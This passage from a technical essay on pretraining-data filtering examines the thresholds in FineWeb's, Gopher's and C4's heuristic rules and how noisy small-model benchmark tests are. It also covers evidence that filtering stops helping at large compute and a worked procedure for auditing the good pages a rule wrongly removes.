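Yet the experiment probably used a threshold of 0.01, judging by the share of tokens the rule removed. Hugging Face reports that duplicated lines made up 0.0058 of the characters in the better version of the 2013 crawl. If that is an average over pages, at most 5.8% of the pages can have a share of 0.1 or more, because otherwise those pages alone would push the average higher. The rule removed 12.47% of the tokens in the test, more than twice that limit. This isn't proof, because the test used a different crawl and the 12.47% counts tokens, not pages.

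The main text gives a removal share of 3.73% for the short-line rule, but the table gives 3.37% and lists 3.73% for the looser limit of 0.69. A looser limit can't remove more text than a stricter one from the same data, so the two percentages in the table are probably swapped and the main text is right.

These slips don't affect the finished corpus, but anyone who copies a threshold from the paper could end up with a limit ten times too loose.

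### How much of the difference is chance?

A benchmark with 1,000 questions is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,000) = 0.016

A score of 43% therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging eight independent benchmarks divides this by √8, to about 0.55 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.78 points if the models had answered different questions. The table's scores span only 0.90 points, or 0.82 without the probable misprint.

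But the models all answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. A hard question lowers both scores and drops out when one is subtracted from the other. Only the questions on which the models disagree add uncertainty. Here is an invented result for two models on 1,000 questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 350 | 85 |
| **Model A wrong** | 75 | 490 |

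Model A scores 43.5% and model B 42.5% on the same 1,000 questions. They disagree on 160 of them, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.16 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 points. It would be 2.2 points if each model had answered a separate set of questions. Averaged over eight such benchmarks, the standard error for shared questions falls to 0.45 points. The two punctuation rules differ by 0.13 points, far less than that. For 0.13 points to be twice the standard error, each of the eight benchmarks would need about 47,000 questions.

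Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in training. Two models trained on the same corpus get different scores if they start from different random weights or read the text in a different order. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks.

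If the standard deviation for FineWeb's models were 1 point on each benchmark, and the benchmarks varied independently, an average over eight benchmarks and two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.25. Chance alone would then produce a typical gap of about 0.88 points between the highest and lowest scores among 16 equally good rules, which is roughly the gap in the table.

Related rules rank close together, though, in a way that chance would rarely produce. All three punctuation rules are in the top seven, and two of the three rules on average line length rank last and second to last. If the 42.93 is a misprint and the third rule belongs with them, the bottom three are all rules on average line length. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about which statistics are useful, but almost none for choosing 0.67 over 0.69.

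Choosing the best of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the top scores are partly due to luck. A fresh test corrects for this. Penedo and colleagues trained models on 350 billion tokens after each stage of their pipeline, and the three new rules together still improved the average score. This result supports the rules as a group, but not their individual thresholds.

### How often do small experiments pick the right data?

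Developers who compare datasets by training small models assume that the datasets would rank in the same order if they trained larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues checked this with 1,050 models of 14 sizes. They compared every pair of their 25 corpora and measured what they call decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better one-billion-parameter model.

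Results from models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would train the better larger model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. This accuracy is good given that the small models used only about 2% of the computation of the larger ones. None of the eight methods tried for fitting a trend through several model sizes improved on it.

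The figure is probably too optimistic for thresholds. The 25 corpora include C4, Dolma, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which differ in their sources, deduplication and classifiers, and no two corpora differ only in one heuristic rule. FineWeb's candidates mostly differ in which few per cent of the tokens they remove, so their true effects must be much closer together and easier to rank wrongly.

Reliability also depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, gave good predictions with very small models. HellaSwag rankings became informative only with much more computation, and SocialIQA (called SIQA in FineWeb's set) was hard to predict at every size.

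*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

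The noise can be large. Scores on ARC Challenge, the harder science set, spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. A builder who stopped training a little earlier could have reached a different conclusion about a rule.

FineWeb's team relied on HellaSwag for the C4 test and considered it one of the benchmarks with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, while Heineman and colleagues use it as an example of scores that lie too close together. Both may be right, because how well HellaSwag separates corpora depends on the size of the experiment. FineWeb's test runs used about 40% as much computation as the largest runs in *DataDecide*, so they were probably large enough for HellaSwag to show differences between corpora.

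Some improvements take almost no extra work. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging several checkpoints makes predictions more reliable, and the scores in the team member's reply to bpwl0121 were averaged this way. Magnusson and colleagues recommend replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If a rule raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.24 but a wrong answer still has 0.30, the model is marked wrong both times, and only the probability shows the improvement.

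### Dolma's test and a contradiction

Soldaini and colleagues ran a similar experiment for Dolma, with models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on up to 150 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered text with text filtered by four sets of rules: all of Gopher's, all of C4's, C4's terminal punctuation rule alone, and that rule combined with Gopher's. They scored the models on eight benchmarks and measured perplexity.

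The terminal punctuation rule alone did better than either full set of rules, and combining it with Gopher's rules did best. The Gopher rules marked 15.23% of the characters and the terminal punctuation rule marked 22.73%, so the combination must remove between 22.73% and 37.96%, depending on how much the two overlap.

Adding the rest of the C4 rules to the terminal punctuation rule made the models worse in Dolma's test but better in FineWeb's test on HellaSwag.

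Differences in the starting text may explain part of the conflict. Dolma used Common Crawl's WET text after a program had deleted paragraphs that recurred across many pages. FineWeb used freshly extracted text that had already passed Gopher's rules. The two teams may also have programmed C4's rules differently, and some of the difference could be due to chance. Whatever the cause, a test result from one pipeline may not hold for another.

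Soldaini and colleagues also asked whether the rules duplicate a trained quality filter. They used a small language model trained on Wikipedia to sort pages into three groups by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. The top group held 21.9% of the content, the middle 28.5% and the bottom 49.6%. To the team's surprise, these proportions hardly changed after they applied the rules.

The rules must therefore have removed about the same share of each group, from the most Wikipedia-like to the least. The team concludes that the two kinds of filter respond to different things, so a builder who has one may still benefit from the other. Whether removing text equally across the groups is a strength depends on how far Wikipedia is the right standard.

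### What the benchmarks reward

When builders select rules by benchmark score, the benchmarks determine what counts as good text. Hugging Face openly calls text lower quality if it lowers the model's performance in the company's tests.

The team needed benchmarks on which a small model's scores would vary little between runs, rise steadily during training and be better than guessing. Short factual questions with a fixed set of answers meet these conditions. A test of writing verse would probably meet none of them, because a model of 1.71 billion parameters writes poor verse and judges disagree about its quality. These conditions could therefore exclude poetry from the tests without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

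All eight benchmarks use complete, conventional English, and most favor models trained on facts or plain descriptions of everyday events. A rule that removes unpunctuated text can therefore raise the average score even if it makes the model worse at following a forum thread.

The tests also left out program code. The team judged the curly bracket rule, which mainly affects pages about programming, by its effect on HellaSwag's everyday descriptions. In FineWeb's datasheet, the team warns that code is probably scarce in the corpus and suggests adding it from elsewhere.

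Code tests used to be impractical at this size because small models solve almost none of the problems. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability of the correct program instead of counting solved problems, which raised decision accuracy on two code benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. The same change didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks.

A builder could measure the effect of removing verse and forum speech in much the same way, by calculating perplexity on poems and threads held back from training. This test needs no judges, and because it scores every token, it should be less noisy than 1,000 multiple-choice questions. FineWeb's team measured perplexity on Reddit and other sources to compare FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, but its table of candidate rules has only the benchmark average. A second column for perplexity on poems would have shown how much each rule reduced a model's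 ability to predict them.

Hugging Face also mentions having people compare texts written by the finished models. It considers this method the closest to real use but too slow and expensive. The models also usually need further training first, so that they can hold a conversation.

### Would untested rules be better?

Testing thresholds on small models is still better than choosing them by eye. A threshold chosen by eye also fails to account for verse and forum speech, and nobody has checked whether it helps at all. Small experiments in *DataDecide* predicted the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, which is better than guessing.

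All 16 of FineWeb's candidate rules looked promising on the histograms, but the team dropped 13 of them after testing. The full version of the rule on average line length scored lower than almost every other candidate. The tests also showed that a rule removing 10% of the tokens could work as well as one removing 30%.

Small-model scores can still mislead builders about how much text a rule removes, because every model trained on the same number of tokens, as in Gopher's experiment. The rule on frequent word sequences removed 56.71% of the text, and the model trained on what remained scored 42.58, the same as the model for a rule that removed less than 4%. When scores are this close, the rule that removes less text is the safer choice.

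## Do the rules still help when models are larger?

Filtering helps when a developer has more text than it has the computing power to train on. The small-model tests for FineWeb and Dolma met that condition, since neither team came close to running out of web pages. The advantage may disappear once computing power outgrows the supply of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a fixed pool of web text for as long as it helped, and the larger models did best on the unfiltered pool. The title alludes to an essay by Richard Sutton, whose lesson they apply to mean that hand-designed filters eventually lose to simpler approaches that make better use of growing computation.

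### More text than compute, or more compute than text

The cost of a strict filter depends on how often the training run must go over what the filter leaves. If a pool has P tokens, the filter keeps a share f, and the run trains on D tokens, then

passes = D ÷ (f × P)

If a training run makes less than one pass over the data, some of the text goes unused, so the builder can discard more. After the first full pass, the model trains on the same pages again.

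Li and colleagues designed *DataComp-LM* for the situation where the pool holds far more text than the model trains on. Their standard run uses 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion, which is 57 times as large. Keeping only 2.1% of the pool still leaves about 165 billion tokens, enough to train without repeating any data. Strict filtering worked well under these conditions. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, adding a quality classifier to RefinedWeb's rules raised the average score from 27.5 to 30.2.

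The team also checked whether datasets rank in the same order when tested with small models as with larger ones. Across ten datasets, scores from models of 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with scores from models of 6.9 billion. That is reassuring, but at each of the benchmark's five scales, the pool of text is about 57 times the size of the training run. No run was short of text, so the check couldn't have shown whether a shortage would reverse the rankings.

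### Training on the unfiltered pool

Mohri and colleagues created the shortage on purpose. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues had extracted from Common Crawl. They then looked for the best loss each dataset could give at any cost:

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all M and N

Here D is the dataset, M the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. M ranged from 15 million to 7 billion, and the longest runs trained on the same text more than a hundred times. For each model the team tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameter values smaller and so makes memorising harder. The experiments took over 20,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

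The team measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-generated texts. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are filtered corpora, so any bias in the choice of tests would favour the filters.

The team used the smallest sample to compare the unfiltered pool with five filtered versions. The last column shows the same shares applied to the full pool.

| Filter | Share of tokens left | Left from 670 million | Left from 240 trillion |
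|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 240 trillion |
| Gopher's stop-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million | 121 trillion |
| Gopher's repetition rules | 45.3% | 304 million | 109 trillion |
| English test | 28.2% | 189 million | 68 trillion |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million | 31 trillion |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million | 5 trillion |

The stop-word rule removes half the pool here, but under 10% of pages failed it when Lucy and colleagues applied it to English websites. If a tenth of the English tokens in this pool failed too, they would account for about 3 of the 49.6 percentage points that the rule removes. Nearly all the rest must be text that the English test also rejects, so on a mixed-language pool the rule is mainly a crude language filter. It can also let non-English text through. Mohri and colleagues describe it as requiring two *occurrences* of the listed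 words, so a Dutch page that uses "of", the Dutch word for "or", twice would pass.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the four sets made with rules or the English test. Its loss on the unfiltered pool was still falling after 100 billion tokens, about 150 passes over the pool, but it showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

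As computation increased, the pool went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. At every level of computation, at least two other datasets did better than the set made with Gopher's repetition rules. Those rules might still be useful inside a full pipeline. Used alone, they left in text in every language, while all three tests were in English.

The comparison with RefinedWeb's rules mixes the effect of dropping other languages with the effect of dropping badly formed pages. However, the pool also beat the version filtered only by the English test, so some of the text that failed that test must have helped the models predict English. That text may have been in other languages, or it may have been English in a form that the test scores low, such as product lists.

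The DCLM pipeline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens are very few for a billion-parameter model. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, seven times what a fair comparison would allow, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

### Random strings and shuffled words

If large models can use ordinary web junk, some worse text should still harm them. Mohri and colleagues made two kinds and added them to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random, producing documents that begin like "htb hqovl bwdws wesqae". For the second, they took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words within each page.

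Adding shuffled pages or random strings to the training data hurt the smallest model. The harm shrank with larger models, and for shuffled pages it became a benefit. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except in the most extreme mixture, which had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Even with that mixture, the loss was still falling when training stopped. Adding a small amount of random strings also helped slightly.

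Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text keeps some information. For example, shuffling the words of "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" near "Paris". The gain from shuffled text vanished when they measured loss only on the first word of a document, where a model has no earlier words to indicate the kind of text.

A second explanation, which they also consider for the random strings, is that noise can act as a regulariser, something that stops a model from memorising its training text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got that benefit without any junk pages. They trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on 75 million tokens of RefinedWeb-style text. Its loss on held-back text reached a low of 4.015 on the 16th pass and then rose. When they replaced 15% of the input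 tokens with random ones, the lowest loss fell to 3.841 and came on the 28th pass.

Those 75 million tokens are close to the 87 million that RefinedWeb's rules left in the smallest pool of the Bitter Lesson study, which tuned weight decay but didn't add noise of this kind. Better regularisation might have kept the filtered text useful for longer. If junk helps because it contains information, the filters are removing something useful, but if it helps only by disturbing the model, a builder can keep the filters and add the noise separately.

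### Why a small model's verdict can reverse

A small model has limited capacity, and whatever it spends on predicting spam it can't spend on prose. Mohri and colleagues work this out for a much simpler predictor, a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The matrix's rank r is roughly the number of separate patterns it can hold, and it stands for model size. The data comes from several sources whose inputs look so different that they never get confused. The lowest possible error is then

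error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

Each σ² is the weight of one pattern in the data, ordered from heaviest to lightest. The predictor captures the r heaviest patterns and loses the others.

Suppose that a corpus is 70% keyword spam and 30% prose, and that each part has one pattern. The two patterns are equally strong and unrelated, so their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A rank-one predictor learns only the pattern with the larger weight, so it learns the spam and fails on the prose. If a filter deletes the spam, the same predictor learns the prose, and the filter looks very effective. A rank-two predictor learns both patterns without the filter, so it gains nothing from the deletion.

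This explains why a filter can stop helping, but not why it can do harm. The harm comes from repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, cite an earlier finding that about four passes over a dataset are as good as new text and that further passes help less and less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a limit on what extra passes can add. In Chen's experiment, the later passes made the model worse. With a filter that keeps 13% of the pool, training reaches this stage much earlier.

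Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already found such a reversal in models that match images to captions. Their filter kept the best 10% of the pairs. After 128 million training examples it was 7.5 percentage points ahead of no filter, but beyond about 450 million it was behind, by which time the model had seen each kept pair some 35 times. They model the loss of value with a half-life:

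value after k repeats = starting value × (½)^(k ÷ τ)

With τ = 10, for example, a pair would keep half its value after 10 repeats and a quarter after 20. A fresh pair of middling quality may then be worth more than a good one repeated 20 times. In the tests, the best threshold loosened as computation grew, which suggests that builders should adjust thresholds gradually instead of choosing between all the rules and none.

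Some bad text should harm a model of any size. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a corpus that often contains "The capital of France is Copenhagen." Nothing in the form of that sentence sets it apart from a true one. They derive how much a filter helps with such errors:

gain = −log( P + (1 − P) × R )

P is the share of relevant training examples that have the right answer. R is the share of wrong examples the filter keeps, divided by the share of right ones it keeps. If P is 0.5 and the filter keeps wrong answers half as often as right ones, the gain is 0.29. If it keeps both equally often, R is 1 and the gain is zero. For the rules of form, R is probably close to 1, because the false sentence about Copenhagen has a capital letter, a full stop and two stop words, just as a true one would.

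Mohri and colleagues also had a language model judge web pages that shared keywords with exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages refuting it by more than ten to one. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, such as medical genetics, so the ratio may be lower on topics where rumours are common.

### How much computation would it take?

In the experiments with one-billion-parameter models, the model trained on unfiltered text needed more passes over larger pools to overtake the one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. It needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion, so a pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as much training. At 80 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text overtook its filtered counterpart on the smallest pool but apparently never would on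 the largest.

Mohri and colleagues extended this pattern to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. In both cases, they predict that training without a filter becomes the better choice at around 10³⁰ operations.

The agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring, because they imply very different models. Under the usual formula for training compute, the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the data, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes.

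The largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the study's estimate, which is based on a 2025 document from xAI. Newer runs may be larger. The predicted crossing point, 10³⁰ operations, is 2,000 times that estimate and ten times the 10²⁹ that one forecast cited in the study gives for 2030. At the speed of Li and colleagues' standard run, a million H100 chips would need about 74 years to reach it.

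The estimate could be far off. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest one tested, and the prediction is for more than a billion times the compute used for the ten passes over 10 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The fitted lines are very straight, but they are based on at most five model sizes, and some of the crossing points used to fit them were projected from runs that stopped before they crossed.

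Duplicates are another reason for doubt. A small random sample of Common Crawl contains few copies of the same page, whereas the whole archive contains many. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-copies made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from a smaller pool, and 83% when they used 20 times as many crawl files. Four passes over the whole archive could therefore mean dozens of passes over its most copied pages. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the difference but don't expect it to change their general conclusion.

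The experiments also measured mainly loss, which is a limited guide to what people will think of a model when they use it. Results on three multiple-choice benchmarks showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier. None of the models were trained further to become assistants, so the experiments can't show whether an assistant pretrained on unfiltered pages is harder to keep from producing spam or abuse.

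### Repeating strictly filtered text

Fang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, which is strictly filtered, with one pass over a RefinedWeb-style set ten times as large. The repeated DCLM-Baseline data gave better results at several compute budgets, provided that they raised weight decay for those runs.

That condition made a large difference. They trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens and evaluated them with the same benchmark score that Li and colleagues used.

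| Passes over DCLM-Baseline text | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

The two studies are compatible, because Fang's team stopped at ten passes. They write that when text is much scarcer than computation, many passes over DCLM-Baseline will probably do worse than a few passes over the larger set. Both datasets had already been through RefinedWeb's hand-written rules, so the experiment supports DCLM's quality classifier but provides little evidence about the rules.

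Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the Bitter Lesson study's claim in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. With models of 80 million active parameters, one pass over raw web text beat 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. But when they held the number of passes constant, more heavily filtered text always gave a lower loss. They think a filter between these two extremes would probably beat both, though they didn't train on text from one. This seems the most useful reading of the evidence for anyone choosing thresholds.

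Jha's team mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have become the usual design for very large models. Repeating the data began to harm these models after four passes, compared with eight for ordinary models, and by 32 passes the mixture-of-experts models had lost their advantage. A strict filter that forces repetition therefore harms them more. Mohri and colleagues tested only ordinary models, and they warn that mixture-of-experts models may be less stable and need more carefully prepared data. Jha's team trained some mixture-of-experts models on raw web text, and repetition harmed them about as much as it did on filtered text.

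### Which builders are short of text?

Most builders of large English models still seem to have more raw text than they can use. Reflection, which still filters its data, began with 245 billion raw pages for Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. At the average page length in Li and colleagues' pool, that is about 290 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as the company trained on.

Unfiltered text may already be the better choice for builders with small collections. On a 10-billion-token pool, it overtook filtered text at 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 390 hours on one H100 chip. A university could afford that, and many languages have far less than 10 billion tokens online. The case for loosening the rules is stronger for those languages than for English, but it would be rash to drop the rules on this evidence alone, since all the tests were in English and much of the supposed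 text in small languages is mislabelled.

Builders can also make small experiments more informative by scaling down the data that the full run will repeat. Zhou and colleagues mixed a small, high-quality dataset with FineWeb and looked for the best proportions. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, a test on a sixteenth of the planned tokens missed the best FineWeb share by 85 percentage points, because the short run barely repeated the high-quality text while the full run would repeat it many times. When the researchers shrank the high-quality dataset by the same factor as the run, the error fell to 10 points.

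The same correction should work for filters, though it was tested on mixtures. Suppose a builder plans to train on 10 trillion tokens, and one filter leaves 2 trillion while a stricter one leaves 1 trillion. The full run would make five passes over the first set and ten over the second. A test of 28 billion tokens, the size of FineWeb's, would normally use fresh text for both and so favour the stricter filter. The builder can match the full run by training on 5.6 billion tokens from the first set five times, and on 2.8 billion from the second ten times.

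## How can the errors of the rules be found and corrected?

Training runs can show that one filter produces a better model than another, but not which good pages a filter deletes. To find those, a person or a model has to read the deleted pages, so the pipeline has to save them.

### Auditing a rule

An audit of this kind has six steps.

1. **Keep the rejected pages**, or a random sample of them.
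2. **Run every rule on every page** and record all the failures. If the program stops at the first failure, the counts depend on the order of the rules.
3. **Count what only one rule removes.** Dropping a rule brings back only the pages that pass all the others. In the *AboutMe* audit, a removed page failed 1.8 of eight rules on average, so this count can be far below the rule's total.
4. **Draw two samples** from those pages, one at random and one from just beyond the threshold, where a small change would take effect.
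5. **Label the samples.** People or a model decide whether the corpus should contain each page, using a written standard and without knowing which rule removed it. Adding some kept pages stops the labellers from assuming that everything in front of them is junk.
6. **Calculate precision**, the share of removed pages that the corpus is better off without, separately for each kind of text.

Suppose a builder tests three rules on a million pages and labels 200 pages for each.

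| Rule | Pages that fail | Fail only this rule | Good pages among 200 | Precision | Good pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 200,000 | 120,000 | 30 | 85% | 18,000 |
| Letters | 40,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 55% | 4,500 |
| Bullets | 5,000 | 200 | 40 | 80% | 40 |

The letter rule has the lowest precision, but the length rule discards four times as many good pages because it removes far more pages overall. The bullet rule has little effect, since other rules also remove 96% of the pages that fail it. With 200 labels, the standard error of the letter rule's precision is 3.5 points, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 60%.

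The sample near the threshold shows what a looser limit would do. If 20,000 of the 120,000 pages that the length rule removes have 40 to 49 words, and labellers approve 80 of 200 pages sampled from this band, lowering the minimum to 40 words would bring back about 8,000 good pages and 12,000 bad ones. The band would contain a sixth of the removed pages but 44% of the good ones. Whether lowering the limit is worthwhile depends on how many of the bad pages a later step would remove.

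Splitting the letter rule's sample by subject can show where the rule fails. If 60 of the 200 pages are mathematics and 54 of those are good, the rule's precision on mathematics is 10%. If 36 of the other 140 are good, its precision on those is 74%. Exempting mathematics would bring back 2,700 good pages and 300 bad ones, while dropping the rule would bring back 4,500 good pages and 5,500 bad ones, so the exemption is the better repair.

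Precision doesn't measure how much of a subject a rule removes, so the builder also needs labels for kept pages. If the letter rule keeps 3,300 good mathematics pages and removes 2,700, it has removed 45% of the 6,000 that pass the other rules.

Counting the pages that only one rule removes can miss errors when rules overlap. The song with three choruses breaks ten of Gopher's 13 repetition limits, so the count would leave it out. A careful builder therefore repeats the count for groups of related rules.

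### CuraWeb's changes to the Gopher rules

In *CuraWeb*, Li and colleagues at Meituan carried out much of this procedure. They sampled pages, labelled them with the help of a model, checked labels by hand and estimated each rule's precision. They then loosened three thresholds and removed five rules.

| Rule | Usual limit | CuraWeb's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | At least 50 | At least 25 |
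| Symbols per word | At most 0.1 | At most 0.38 |
| Share with letters | At least 0.8 | At least 0.26 |
| Lines starting with a bullet | At most 0.9 | None |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | At most 0.3 | None |
| Median word length, required words, text length | Various | None |

The baker's post with seven hashtags, which has 0.117 symbols per word, would now pass. Only two of the five discarded rules, those on bullets and line endings, are separate rules in the Gopher paper. The other three came in through copying, as an earlier section described.

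Pages that a classifier assigns to mathematics, science or code skip the rules and go directly to a model-based filter. With these changes, 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion pages (87.3%) pass, compared with 12.7 billion (32.6%) under the usual rules.

This difference alone doesn't show that the usual rules remove too much useful text, because a pipeline with no rules would keep 100%. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it "clearly proves" this. The next stage, a model-based filter, provides better evidence. It passes 23.2 billion of the 34.2 billion pages. The usual rules would have kept at most 12.7 billion of those, so they would have deleted at least 10.5 billion. They delete 26.4 billion pages in all, so by the model's standard at least about 40% of their removals are mistakes.

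The team reports that the revised rules have a precision of 90% and keep 90% to 95% of the high-quality pages in its test sample. At that precision, the rules still wrongly remove about 500 million pages. The team gives no precision for individual rules, so nobody else can judge whether 0.26 is a better limit for letters than, say, 0.5.

### Whose preferences are in the labels?

These figures all depend on the labelling model. The Meituan team had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 500,000 pages from 0 to 3 on nine qualities, such as writing, coherence and knowledge. The team then trained a much smaller, 300-million-parameter model to imitate those scores across the whole corpus.

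Under the instructions for the writing score, text gets a 0 if it is dominated by errors, including "abnormal symbols, lack of proper spacing/punctuation, repetitive content". Those are largely the surface features that the old rules measured. The forum reply about the sewing machine has no punctuation, so it could score badly even though it solves the problem. The filter also rejects any page that falls below the limit on even one of four scores (writing, coherence, completeness and safety). Li and colleagues report that it removes pages from online communities at well above the average rate, mostly for faults of form such as broken sentences. The filter therefore removes some of the writing that the looser rules let in.

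The model's scores also conflict with one another. After the model-based filter, the remaining pages' average knowledge score fell from 0.675 to 0.400, and their average educational value score fell from 1.11 to 0.89. Selecting for smooth writing apparently removed many pages that the same model had scored as informative. A later step selects for knowledge and educational value and more than reverses the drop, but it can't restore pages that the earlier filter deleted.

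A builder could check whether the model's labels are good enough for evaluating the rules by having several people label a few hundred pages of each kind and comparing their labels with the model's. If the people and the model agree on news articles but not on forum threads, the builder shouldn't rely on the model's labels to evaluate rules that mostly affect forum threads.

### Did the looser rules improve the model?

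*CuraWeb*'s ablation doesn't clearly answer this. Li and colleagues compared their full filtering with "purely rule-based filtering" and found similar benchmark scores, but they report that the full version keeps roughly twice as much high-quality data. However, adding a filter can't increase the number of pages kept, and the revised rules alone keep 34.2 billion pages, compared with 23.2 billion after both steps.

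The claim would make sense if the rule-only version used the old thresholds, because 23.2 billion is 1.8 times 12.7 billion. In that case, the recovered pages neither helped nor harmed the model. If the comparison used the new thresholds, it tested only the model-based filter and not the effect of loosening the rules.

A model of 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of the finished corpus averaged 48.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. It scored 8.2 on a set of school mathematics problems, while the best score from the other corpora was 3.8. The exemption for mathematics probably accounts for less of the gain than the new steps that later selected and sampled pages for their content. Mathematics made up 1.7% of the pages after the rules, 1.5% after a new deduplication process, and 3.8% after the selection and sampling.

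### Are the removed pages hard to predict?

For *Fine PT-PT Web*, the corpus of European Portuguese, Vinagre and colleagues examined removed pages without asking a model for its opinion of them. They measured how well four language models predicted the text, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + …) ÷ number of bytes

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower result means more predictable text. One of the models had trained on pages from this web archive, two were multilingual, and one had trained only on English.

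The team took 10,000 pages removed by each group of rules and 10,000 random pages from the filtered output. For all four models, pages removed by the Gopher quality rules and FineWeb's rules were harder to predict than the output, and pages removed by the repetition rules were the easiest. The order was the same even for the English-only model, which suggests that it reflects the text more than any model's exposure to Portuguese.

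Vinagre and colleagues conclude that the quality rules remove genuinely poor text. Their sample can't support that for the rules as a whole, because they chose the pages that failed each rule by the widest margin. Most of the doubtful cases are near the limit, and a page with 60% of its text in repeated sequences is little evidence about a page just over it.

Predictability is also a poor measure of quality. The study treats pages as bad if they are harder to predict than the output, but also if they are repetitive and easy to predict, so no result could have counted against the rules. Lists of surnames and good poems are both hard to predict. Short pages also tend to score badly whatever their quality, as in Mangosteen's test of page length.

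The paper's examples of removed pages are more informative. One is a notice headed "Educação para uma Cultura de Segurança" (Education for a Culture of Safety), followed by a sentence about a colloquium of that name that a regional education office held with a geography association. The notice is clear and complete, and it repeats only the event's title. At 36 words, it would also have failed the 50-word minimum.

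The paper lists this notice under duplicated sequences of eight words, although the title has only six. The program probably counts the quotation marks on either side as words. A film notice supports this, since its repeated title has six words and two brackets, and the paper lists it under sequences of seven. If so, the program applies stricter limits to titles in quotation marks than to the same titles without them. A reader can suspect this after reading two removed pages, but not from the average predictability of 10,000 pages.

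### Deleting lines instead of pages

Vinagre and colleagues cleaned lines before applying the rules, which keeps good pages that the rules would otherwise reject because of the clutter around their text. In their test collection, made up largely of news sites, 9.19 million pages passed the rules without this cleaning. Deleting lines with fewer than ten letters raised the number to 9.92 million, and also deleting repeated lines within a page raised it to 10.94 million, the 19% gain mentioned earlier.

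On the plumber's page, this cleaning would delete nine of the 15 lines, including the whole menu and "Accept all". It would keep both paragraphs and the tip about the valve seat, which C4's terminal punctuation rule deletes. If the program keeps one copy of each repeated line in the song, 16 of the 24 lines remain, including one copy of the chorus, so the song passes the repetition rules.

But the cleaning also damages documents. It removes lines with fewer than ten letters, so a recipe loses "200 g flour" and "2 eggs", and a court transcript loses the answers "No." and "Yes, twice."

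*FLUX* makes line deletion a design principle and tests it in four versions. For each version, the team trained one 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens.

| Version | Tokens left after deduplication | Average score |
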